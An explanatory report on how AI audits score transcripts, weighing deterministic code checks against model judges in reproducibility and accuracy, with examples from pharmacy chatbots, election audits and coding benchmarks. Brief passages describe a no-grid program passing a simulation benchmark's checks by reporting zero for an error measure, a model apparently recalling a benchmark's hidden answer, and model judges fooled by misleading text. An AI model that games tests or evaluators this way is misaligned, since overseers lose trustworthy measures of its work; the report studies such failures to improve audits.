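# Reproducibility and accuracy in AI audits: deterministic checks compared with model judges

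## How an audit of an AI system reaches a finding

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system against stated criteria, carried out so that other people can rely on the result. The system might be a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes an audit as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria". Some audits only check whether a developer's claims about its system are true. Others assess whether the system deserves trust, regardless of what the developer has claimed. NTIA uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations, which excludes a company's examination of its own product.

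The law sometimes requires an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, as TechTarget notes, requires an independent third-party audit of AI that employers use in employment matters. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, audits of the most capable general-purpose models were voluntary, only a few developers took part, and evaluators depended on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They want a rule that payment must never depend on the result, but they doubt that this is enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

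The people who rely on an AI audit are mostly outsiders, such as users, policymakers, investors and insurers. An insurer deciding whether to cover a business built on someone else's model cannot inspect that model, and much of what the auditor saw is confidential. The insurer receives only a handful of findings, which are conclusions the auditor reports, such as "the assistant broke this rule in 10% of conversations".

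### From criteria to a report

Auditors may observe how a system behaves, but they may also interview staff, read incident reports or inspect security. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a model in isolation cannot settle whether a company is managing its risks. For findings about behaviour, auditors follow roughly the same steps each time. They choose criteria, collect transcripts, score each one, aggregate the scores, compare the total with a threshold and write the report.

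*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a small study, tested automated scoring on two workplace writing tools, one of which turns a manager's notes into a performance review. The criteria came from each tool's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A language model drafted yes/no questions from those instructions, and human experts then checked them. The performance reviews had fifteen questions, including whether the text stays within 200 words and whether its tone is constructive. Shergadwala excluded ratings from 1 to 5 and dropped every conditional instruction, such as "if the employee is ready for promotion, add a sentence about it", because a scorer who finds no such sentence might be unable to tell a correct omission from a failure. This choice of criteria meant that the study could not detect failures to follow conditional instructions.

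The auditor next collects transcripts, which are stored records of what the audited system received and produced. The auditor can write test prompts and send them to the system, or sample the logs of real use. Shergadwala could not use real personnel files for privacy reasons, so the study ran four models on each of 80 invented employee profiles, which gave 320 outputs.

Storing the outputs matters because the audited system is usually a language model too, and it may answer the same prompt differently the next day. Saved transcripts remove that variation, so if two people score the same files and get different totals, the difference comes from the scoring.

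Aggregation is ordinary arithmetic. Shergadwala computed a score for each text:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

A review that satisfies seven of eight questions scores 0.875. An auditor concerned with one serious rule more often reports the share of transcripts that break it. The auditor then compares that share with a threshold, which may come from a contract, a company policy or a regulation. The comparison gives a pass or a fail, so a small difference in the count can change the result.

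Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for the audit report: what the audit covered, how much assurance it gives, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and the recommendations. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Outsiders might get a redacted version, while the board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one. The report should also list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, because an update can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks.

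### Two ways to score the same text

Most of these steps look much the same whoever or whatever does the scoring. Scoring itself is where auditors have a real choice of instrument. Human readers can do it, but a large audit may involve far more text than people can read, so auditors automate. Take this short performance review, invented for illustration:

> Dana Ruiz led the March billing migration and finished it two weeks early. Her documentation was thin, and colleagues often had to ask her how the new system worked. Next quarter she should write a short guide before each launch.

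Is it within 200 words? One line of code in the programming language Python answers that:

`len(text.split()) <= 200`

The code splits the text at spaces and line breaks, counts the pieces, gets 40, and returns "True". This is a deterministic check, meaning fixed code that always returns the same verdict on the same transcript. Other examples are a keyword search and a unit test, which is a small program that runs code the assistant has written and compares the output with the right answer. Someone had to decide what counts as a word (the line above treats "two-week" as one), but that decision is visible in the code and applies identically to every transcript.

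Code cannot directly check whether a review's tone is constructive. An auditor could search for a list of harsh words, but the search might flag "thin" in this review, even though the review names a fault and immediately suggests a remedy. Auditors usually use a model judge instead, which is a language model instructed to score transcripts against written criteria. Researchers also call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

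The judge's instructions can be short. Shergadwala's prompt describes the model as "a strict and fair evaluator", then supplies the original instructions, the text and the list of questions. For each question, the model must return a brief justification and a "Yes" or "No". Given the review of Dana Ruiz, a judge might answer "Yes" and add that the text pairs a criticism with a specific suggestion. That answer is sensible and close to what a human reader might write. The instructions don't guarantee that the same judge would return the same answer on a second run, so an auditor has to test for that.

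A model judge can also attempt the word count, but it is poorly suited to the task because a language model does not process text as words.

### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A model judge produces all its text, including its verdict, by repeating this process.

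How the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the software draws from adjusted probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to answer and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". At temperature 1, it will answer "Yes" in about 70% of runs. At temperature 0.5, it will do so in about 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, and at a setting of exactly zero, software picks the most probable token every time.

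At any higher temperature the pick involves chance, which comes from a random number generator. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. Fixing the seed should therefore fix the picks, provided that the model computes the same probabilities each time. In practice the probabilities can vary because of the hardware and the way providers run their models, so even a judge at temperature zero may not produce exactly the same output each time.

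Small differences early in an answer can also affect what the model writes later. Shergadwala's format puts the justification before the verdict, so the model computes its "Yes" or "No" from text that includes its own justification. A different word in the justification will often leave the verdict unchanged, but it might change the verdict on a borderline transcript.

### One rule, 1,000 transcripts

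Shergadwala recommends using code to check every rule it can verify, and keeping model judges for tone, reading comprehension and similar matters of meaning. This is good advice, and it is easy to apply to word counts and tone, but it is harder to apply to rules about meaning that code can approximate.

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant that must never tell a customer what dose of a prescription medicine to take. An auditor collects 1,000 transcripts, and the assistant breaks the rule in 100 of them, so the true violation rate is 10%. A real auditor would not know this rate in advance, but this example assumes it so that the results of each scoring method can be compared with it.

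A deterministic check for a rule against dosing advice could flag every transcript in which the assistant writes a number followed by "mg". It would catch "take 50 mg tonight" but miss "take two of the white ones", and it would wrongly flag a reply that only repeats the strength on the label. A model judge given the rule in plain words has a fair chance of getting all three right, but it may return different verdicts on the same unclear transcript when run again.

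Now add a threshold. Say the pharmacy's contract with the supplier of the assistant tolerates violations in at most 8% of conversations, which means that this assistant ought to fail. The following counts are made up, but they show how the scoring can decide the outcome:

| Scoring | Transcripts flagged | Reported rate | Result at the 8% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 10.0% | Fail |
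| Deterministic check, any run | 75 | 7.5% | Pass |
| Model judge, first run | 84 | 8.4% | Fail |
| Model judge, second run | 79 | 7.9% | Pass |

The deterministic check gives the same wrong result every time the audit is repeated on the same files. The model judge comes closer to the truth on both runs, but its results differ, so the supplier could use the second to dispute the first. An insurer reading either report would see only one percentage.

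Some uncertainty remains whichever method the auditor picks, because the 1,000 transcripts are a sample from a much larger number of conversations. If the auditor drew them at random, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even with perfect scoring, the plausible range would run from roughly 8.1% to 11.9%, which is only just clear of the threshold and leaves little room for scoring errors.

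### Why the choice matters now

Until recently, the question of how an AI audit reaches a finding concerned a fairly small group of evaluators. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for their safety controls are due a month after that deadline.

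Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the labs' pledges to hire auditors remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists prescribes a method of measurement. The new auditors also have little settled practice to copy. Brundage and colleagues wrote at the start of the year that frontier AI auditing, in their demanding sense of the term, did not yet exist, and that standards for third-party assessment were still nascent.

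They propose that audit procedures be automated and reproducible "wherever feasible", and that auditors make sure a test measures what it is supposed to. The pharmacy's auditor would have trouble doing both. Should an audit prefer fixed code, which gives the same verdict every time, or a model judge, which is better at interpreting what it scores?

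## What reproducibility and accuracy mean, and how they can conflict

People use "reproducible" to mean at least four things, and fixed code guarantees only some of them. "Accurate" is also complicated, because an instrument can be wrong by the same amount every time, or right on average but wrong on most individual runs.

### Four kinds of reproducibility

Suppose the supplier of the pharmacy's assistant disputes the auditor's finding and wants it checked. The simplest check is a replay, which runs the same computation with the auditor's files, code and settings to see whether the output is identical. The strictest version requires bitwise identical output, meaning equal in every stored digit. The auditor could also test repeatability by scoring the same transcripts again with the same setup and seeing how far the total moves. A rival firm could test reproducibility, in the sense used in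 metrology (the science of measurement), by scoring those transcripts with its own staff and machines. The supplier could test replicability by paying for 1,000 new conversations and a new audit to see whether the conclusion holds up.

| Kind | What stays the same | What may change | Does fixed code guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Transcripts, code, settings, seed | Nothing that affects the computation | Yes, if someone has kept all of these |
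| Repeatability | Transcripts, auditor, procedure, equipment | Only what the auditor cannot control | Yes |
| Reproducibility between auditors | Transcripts | Auditor, place, equipment, perhaps the procedure | Only if the other auditors use the same code |
| Replicability | The question | Transcripts and everything else | No |

Most laboratories would use ISO 5725 here. Its first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO, 2023), treats repeatability and reproducibility as two ends of one scale. Under repeatability conditions, every influence on the measurement stays constant, so the results vary as little as the method allows. Under reproducibility conditions, the laboratory, operator and equipment all differ, and the results vary the most. Intermediate conditions, where only some of these factors differ, lie between the two.

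ISO and the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, both include a short period between measurements among the conditions for repeatability. If an auditor uses a model judge that runs on a provider's servers and gets a different total for the same transcripts three months later, the judge may be unstable, or the provider may have updated the model. The auditor needs several runs close together to distinguish between these explanations.

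ISO's reproducibility conditions keep the method the same, but JCGM allows different measuring systems to use different procedures. JCGM's definition would therefore cover a comparison between one firm that scores with code and another that employs human readers. JCGM also advises stating, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. Readers learn very little from a claim that an audit result is reproducible unless the report lists those conditions.

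Computational researchers often define reproducibility differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines it as getting consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. This is close to what this account calls replay. According to the report, "near bitwise agreement" can be expected in many cases. A computer scientist may therefore use the word for a test that keeps everything fixed, while a metrologist uses it for one that changes almost everything except the thing being measured.

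The National Academies reserve "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. They expect less of it than of reproducibility. A failure to replicate may come from a mistake or from a previously unknown source of variation, and whether a result has been replicated is often a matter of degree. If one audit of the pharmacy's assistant found violations in 10% of conversations and a second found them in 9% of fresh conversations, few people would call the first audit wrong.

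### Accuracy, bias, variance and validity

ISO defines accuracy as the closeness of a test result to the true value, and divides it into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true value. Its usual measure is bias, the average result minus the true value. Precision is how close the results are to one another. Its usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single result from the average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. An older usage restricted "accuracy" to what ISO now calls trueness. ISO says it coined "trueness" because members of some professions, including doctors and lawyers, objected to the word "bias" on philosophical grounds.

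The word "accuracy" is still somewhat ambiguous. According to JCGM's entry on measurement accuracy, people apply it to a single value, a set of values or an instrument, and there is no established method for expressing it as a number. Anyone who reports accuracy as a number has therefore chosen a formula, and a different formula might rank two instruments differently.

In practice, laboratories replace the true value with an accepted reference value, which may come from theory, a certified measurement or expert consensus. No physical standard exists for "told a customer what dose to take", so an AI auditor mostly has to rely on consensus. For example, three pharmacists might read a transcript and vote. If they split two to one, the reference value is itself doubtful, and some of the model judge's apparent error may be the pharmacists' error.

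ISO 5725-1 applies only to results on a continuous scale, such as a temperature, and was not written for classification. A rate calculated from 1,000 verdicts behaves much like a continuous result, but a single "Yes" or "No" does not. A draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, adds a chapter on classifying things into categories. It calls this activity "examination" to distinguish it from measurement.

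For yes/no verdicts, two older quantities do most of the work. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a check flags, and specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it leaves unflagged. If the true violation rate is $\pi$, a check with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ reports on average

$$r = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

The first term counts violations caught and the second counts false alarms. Missed violations lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it, so the two kinds of error can cancel. A check that missed 40 of the 100 violations and wrongly flagged 40 harmless transcripts would report exactly 10%, with no bias, although 80 of its verdicts were wrong. An auditor who wants to show the supplier particular failures needs the individual verdicts to be right as well as the total.

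A measure is valid for a finding if it measures what the finding is about. The line of Python that counts words in a performance review is valid for "the review is within 200 words" but not for "the review is concise", because a short review can still be padded. Making the count more precise would not fix this. In the pharmacy, a search for numbers followed by "mg" accurately counts how often the assistant writes them. It becomes biased only when the auditor reports the count as the rate of dosing advice.

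### A worked example

Suppose the auditor checks the same 1,000 pharmacy transcripts, 100 of which break the rule, with a different keyword check and model judge whose error rates are known. The keyword check has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99. The model judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. These numbers are invented, but they represent a common trade-off in which the keyword check misses many more violations than the model judge but flags fewer harmless transcripts.

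The keyword check flags 60 of the violations and 9 of the 900 harmless transcripts, 69 in total, so it reports 6.9% on every run. The judge flags on average 90 violations and 27 harmless transcripts, 117 in total, or 11.7%.

The judge's total will vary, and the size of the variation depends on how its errors arise. Assume that each verdict is an independent draw, as if the judge tossed a weighted coin for every transcript. A draw with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the variances of independent draws add up:

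$$100 \times 0.90 \times 0.10 + 900 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 35.2$$

The square root is about 5.9 transcripts, or 0.6 percentage points. So most runs will land between 10.5% and 12.9%.

To compare a steady error with a varying one, statisticians usually take the average squared distance from the truth, the mean squared error. Let $X$ be the rate reported on one run, $\mu$ its average over many runs and $\theta$ the true rate. The error on a single run splits into two pieces:

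$$X - \theta = (X - \mu) + (\mu - \theta)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each piece plus a cross term, $2(X - \mu)(\mu - \theta)$. Over many runs the cross term averages to zero, because $X$ falls above its own average as much as below it. That leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

For the keyword check this is $3.1^2 + 0$. For the judge it is $1.7^2 + 0.59^2$, or about 3.24. The square root of each result is the typical error in percentage points.

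| | Keyword check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported rate (truth: 10%) | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Bias | −3.1 points | +1.7 points |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 | 0.6 points |
| Typical error | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |

The judge is more accurate here, even though its results can vary between runs. Even a run at the top of its usual range, 12.9%, would be slightly closer to the true value than the keyword check's result.

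This ranking depends on how often the audited system breaks the rule. ISO notes that a method's accuracy can differ at each level of the quantity it measures. If the assistant broke the rule in only 5% of conversations, the same keyword check would report about 4%, an error of 1 point. The judge would average about 7.4%, with a typical error of 2.4 points, because there would be more harmless transcripts to flag by mistake. The two instruments are about equally accurate when the true rate is around 7.5%. An auditor therefore can't tell which instrument will give the more accurate rate just from knowing that a judge "understands the text better".

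Mean squared error also treats an overstatement and an understatement of the same size as equally bad. Someone worried about patients might prefer the judge even when the true violation rate is 5%, because it misses 10% of violations and the keyword check misses 40%. The supplier might reasonably prefer the keyword check.

### Averaging removes variance and leaves bias

An auditor can run the judge several times and report the mean. With $k$ independent runs the variance falls to $1/k$ of its original size, while the bias stays where it was:

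$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{k}$$

Averaging five runs reduces the judge's typical error from 1.80 points to 1.72. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.70, but more runs can't reduce it further because their average converges on 11.7%, which is 1.70 points from the true rate. Most of this judge's error is bias. Repeating the keyword check doesn't reduce its error at all. To remove bias, the auditor needs outside information, such as a set of transcripts that experts have labelled, to estimate the error rates and correct the reported figure.

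Instead of averaging the totals, the auditor could run the judge three times and take the majority verdict on each transcript. If every verdict were an independent draw, the chance of catching a violation would rise from 90% to about 97%, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 3% to under 0.3%, and the reported rate would be very close to 10%. But independence is an optimistic assumption. A judge that misreads "take two of the white ones" will probably misread it again on the next run, and voting won't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

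In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found consistent mistakes of this sort in two small language models used as judges. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 300 answers three times each and gave 97.3% of them the same score every time. But its scores were about 23 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the average of nine human raters, and averaging its three runs could barely reduce that gap.

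A biased but stable check can still show whether a system is improving, as long as the check's sensitivity stays the same. If a new version of the assistant halves the true violation rate from 10% to 5%, the rate reported by the keyword check falls from 6.9% to about 4%, which is the right direction but a bit less than 60% of the true change. But if a new version gives just as much dosing advice and says "two tablets" where the old one said "50 mg", the check will report the same false improvement every time it is run.

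Replaying an audit also shows none of the sampling error, because a replay reuses the original sample. On a different random sample of 1,000 conversations, the keyword check would usually report a figure between about 5.3% and 8.5%.

### A stuck thermometer and a recorded seed

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does well on repeatability, reproducibility and replicability, but it can still be wrong. It gives the same reading every time, and a second laboratory using the same faulty model will get that reading too, in any room. If the room is at 5 degrees, the reading is off by 15. ISO's definition of precision allows for this, since precision depends only on random errors and has no connection to the true value.

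A line of code that returns "no violation" for every transcript gives the same results on any computer, and auditors who run it on new transcripts will all find a violation rate of 0% too. Its verdicts are even correct for 90% of the 1,000 transcripts, because 900 of them are harmless. Agreement between auditors is evidence about the assistant only if their tools would have given different results had the assistant behaved differently.

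A random procedure can be replayed if its seed is recorded. Suppose the auditor uses a random number generator to draw 1,000 transcripts from 50,000 logged conversations, and writes down the seed. The selection is random in the statistical sense, since every conversation had the same chance of inclusion, but anyone with the logs, the seed and the same software can draw exactly the same 1,000.

However, identical results from a recorded seed are not evidence of precision. ISO defines precision by the agreement of independent results, and a second run with the same seed only repeats the first. To measure how much the result depends on chance, the auditor has to repeat the run with different seeds and compare the results. The original seed is still needed so that others can confirm what was done.

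Someone could also cheat by choosing the seed. If the true violation rate is 10%, about one random sample in 50 contains 80 violations or fewer, which would meet the 8% limit in the pharmacy's contract even with perfect scoring. Someone who tried a hundred seeds in private would probably find such a sample. They could then publish the seed, and anyone who replayed the selection would get the same sample.

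### Public dice rolls in election audits

After a vote, many election officials in the United States run a risk-limiting audit, in which people examine paper ballots by hand until there is strong enough evidence that a full hand count would confirm the announced outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* explains that this can require far fewer ballots than a full count, provided that officials choose them at random by suitable means. Officials choose the ballots in public because the losing side has reason to suspect the selection.

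To audit its 2025 election, Colorado rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting. The digits formed the seed 54023377576816319259, which the state published and entered into open-source software. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes the resulting selection as "both truly random and replicable". Pennsylvania rolled its dice on a live webcast in 2022, according to Votebeat (2022). In California, the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains that members of the public help roll the dice and that observers can reproduce the sample themselves. Georgia began audits in 20 counties the same way in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

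Software turns the seed into a list of ballots through a hash function, which converts any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) recommends a standard one called SHA-256. The software combines the seed with a counter $k$ that runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, computes the hash, which is a number of up to 78 digits, and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of ballots $N$:

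$$b_k = \text{SHA-256}(\text{seed}, k) \bmod N$$

Each $b_k$ is the position of a ballot to examine. Every step after the dice rolls is deterministic, so all the unpredictability comes from the rolls.

When an audit relies on a random sample, the order of events matters as much as the arithmetic. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) warns that if the random seed is known before officials fix the order of the ballots, an adversary might arrange the stacks so that the selected ballots support a dishonest result. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* recommends generating the seed only after officials have published the reported outcome and the vote records. An AI auditor could do the same by having the company hand over a frozen copy of its logs, then rolling dice in front of both parties to generate the seed, so that neither could manipulate the sample.

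Public random seeds can be useful in vote counts as well as in audits. In New South Wales, Australia, the counting procedure involved random choices, so an honest recount could give a different result. *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2016) proposed publishing the seed, the generator and the source code. Outsiders could then check the random choices, and a recount would give the same result unless somebody had entered a ballot wrongly.

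Whether a procedure is random and whether it can be replayed are separate questions. Colorado's ballot selection is random, yet anyone can replay it. A keyword check involves no randomness, but nobody can run it again if the auditor loses the list of keywords. A model judge at temperature zero also makes no deliberate random choices, but nobody can replay it once the provider withdraws the model.

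### When the two virtues conflict

Often they don't. For a rule about length, code is both replayable and free of bias. At a true violation rate of 5%, the pharmacy's keyword check is both the steadier instrument and the one with the more accurate rate. A conflict arises when the rule concerns meaning, the available code measures only a rough substitute for it, and the code's bias outweighs everything that is wrong with the judge:

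$$\text{bias}_{\text{code}}^2 > \text{bias}_{\text{judge}}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}_{\text{judge}}}{k}$$

In the 10% example, the left side is 9.6 and the right side is 3.2 for a single run. An auditor who chose the keyword check would accept a typical error more than two-thirds larger to get the same result on every run.

That exchange can still be worth making, because replay also protects against a dishonest auditor. The mean squared error describes an auditor who reports whatever the instrument returns, and an outsider cannot assume that the auditor does so. If the judge's total varies from run to run, an auditor could run it ten times and report the result the client likes best. A second auditor who got a different number could not prove that anything improper had happened.

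Keeping records gives some of the same protection. The National Academies recommend that researchers make intermediate results and outputs available for steps that are nondeterministic and cannot be reproduced even in principle. If an auditor keeps all 1,000 of the judge's verdicts, others can recount the 117 flags and read the disputed transcripts. But they can't reproduce the judging, and the records don't show how many other runs the auditor discarded.

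The auditor could instead try to make the judge replayable by running a fixed copy of an openly available model on hardware the auditor controls. In the example, removing all of the judge's variance would reduce its typical error only from 1.8 points to 1.7. If the replayable model were weaker than the original judge and had a bias above 1.8 points, the audit would become replayable but less accurate.

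## How often deterministic checks are wrong

A deterministic check uses something a program can read exactly, such as a string, a number or the output of a test, as a stand-in for what the auditor wants to know. It errs when the stand-in is inaccurate, as with the pharmacy auditor's search for "mg".

Deterministic checks have no single error rate because they differ too much from one another, as a word counter does from a keyword search. Most of the measurements are of programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key and tests that run software written by a model, both of which seem like easy tasks for fixed code.

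### Answer checkers in mathematics

A mathematics checker extracts the final answer from a model's response, standardizes the notation and compares the result with the key. It can mark a correct answer wrong when the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5", because these are the same number but different strings. A programmer can add a rule for fractions, but some equivalences depend on context. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that 0.5π can equal 90° in geometry, and that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes".

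To find out how often such cases matter, they took 1,000 problems from each of four collections and gathered two responses to each problem from language models of varying strength, 8,000 responses in all. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. Because these reference labels came from a model judge, two people independently labelled 1,000 examples to test it. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's, at 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

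Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which differs from ISO's use of the term. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On responses from one strong open model, three widely used checkers all had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was only 86%, so they marked about one correct answer in seven as wrong. On general science questions, recall fell below 60%.

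The checkers also missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. One checker recognized, on average, 92% of the correct answers from two stronger models that reason at length before answering, and a much higher share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules handle badly.

A biased check can compare systems fairly only if its bias is the same for each of them. Suppose an old model answers 70% of problems correctly and a checker marks 98% of those correct answers as correct. A new model answers 75% correctly, but the checker marks only 92% of those as correct. Ignoring the rare false acceptances, the old model scores 68.6% and the new one 69.0%, so a real gain of five points is measured as 0.4 points.

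Two auditors who both use "a standard checker" may get different results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that fed rewritten but mathematically identical answers to four configurations of common checkers. The most tolerant configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of the answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed a small relative error. An audit report that names the library but not its settings therefore omits information that can change the finding.

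### Adding a model judge

Huang and colleagues sent a model judge only the answers that the code had rejected, because the answers it accepts are nearly always right. One fairly small judge accepted 59% of the correct answers that the code had rejected, and 79% of all the answers it accepted were correct.

A judge with those figures can still make the reported success rate more accurate, because it only grades the answers the checker rejects. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker that has a recall of 86% and never accepts a wrong answer will accept 602 and reject 98 correct answers along with the 300 wrong ones. If the judge performs as above, it accepts about 58 of those correct answers and about 15 of the wrong ones. The reported success rate rises from 60.2% to 67.5%, compared with a true rate of 70%.

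In their own tests, the hybrid raised recall by about 3 points over code alone and kept precision above 98%. On one of the harder collections, model judges raised recall from 84% to 92%. The hybrid could also beat a small judge alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy cases that the code gets right. However, many of the judges accepted wrong answers that contained meaningless symbols or text written to mislead them.

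### Unit tests as graders

Unit tests run the program instead of comparing strings, as answer checkers do. The best-known benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that uses unit tests is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and edits the project's code. Hidden tests check that the edit solves the problem and breaks nothing else. These tests mostly come from the change that human developers originally made.

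OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 problems and discard the faulty ones, with three engineers on each problem. The review missed many faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

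One problem required a tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The original developers had written a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. The problem description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used a different one failed before the tests checked what it did.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are more common among problems that a strong model keeps failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more. That is still well above the earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which put the error rate at 5–10%.

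The faults also favoured some models over others. A model that had seen the original solution during training could supply the name or setting that the tests required, so a higher score on these problems might reflect a better memory. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the required setting.

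Tests can also pass work that experts would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. They also reviewed a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejected AI-written changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

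Bad style counts as a testing error if the auditor reports that "the assistant can do a developer's work", but not if the auditor reports only that "the code passes its tests". METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do, since the models had one attempt and no feedback.

METR's maintainers also reviewed a few changes that the tests had rejected, and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. This may differ from OpenAI's finding because OpenAI deliberately examined problems on which a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and came from three projects. Together, the results suggest that overly strict tests are concentrated in the hardest problems, where they matter most for comparing the best models.

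OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions could pass.

Across the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, answer checkers erred mostly by rejecting correct work, and unit tests erred mostly by accepting wrong work. An answer key lists one form of the right answer, so correct answers in unfamiliar forms fail. Unit tests try only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass them and still be wrong on all the others. When researchers increased the number of tests in one popular coding benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. But the direction of error depends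 on what the code checks and who wrote it, as SWE-bench Verified's overly strict tests show.

### Defects in newly built checks

Those benchmarks reused tests that developers had written for other purposes, but purpose-built checks can also be wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) logged 28 defects in the checks they wrote for ReviveBench, a benchmark of 23 tasks in which AI agents revive software that no longer runs or rebuild engineering software from a specification. Of these defects, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The counts can't be read as error rates, because one defect may affect a single case or every run of a task. For all but one of the defects, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

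Several defects came from the reference answers. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference because the reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Another error went undetected because the reference program had generated the expected answers. Testing the check on that program only compared the program's output with itself, so it always passed.

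The worst false acceptance was in a fluid simulation task. A proper solution divides space into a grid and computes the flow step by step. The researchers found that a 134-line program with no grid could pass every check. It copied formulas from the specification and reported zero for an error measure that the check should have calculated itself. Liu and colleagues withdrew a claim from an earlier version of their paper as a result. The strongest models had written real simulations, but no one could tell that from their scores.

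The researchers now solve each task by the prescribed method to see whether the pass mark is reachable, and they found four tolerances that the method could not meet. They also investigate whenever independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the reference. Both practices are useful for auditors, but they don't replace comparing a check's results with human labels on fresh examples, which is the most direct way to learn how often the check is wrong.

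Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, compared a deterministic scorer with human labels. The study asked a small language model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. Jo first scored the answers with a regular expression, a pattern that code searches for in text. On 32 new cases, this scorer disagreed with the human labels on 20, nearly always because it failed to detect the model's recommendation, which can be worded in many ways.

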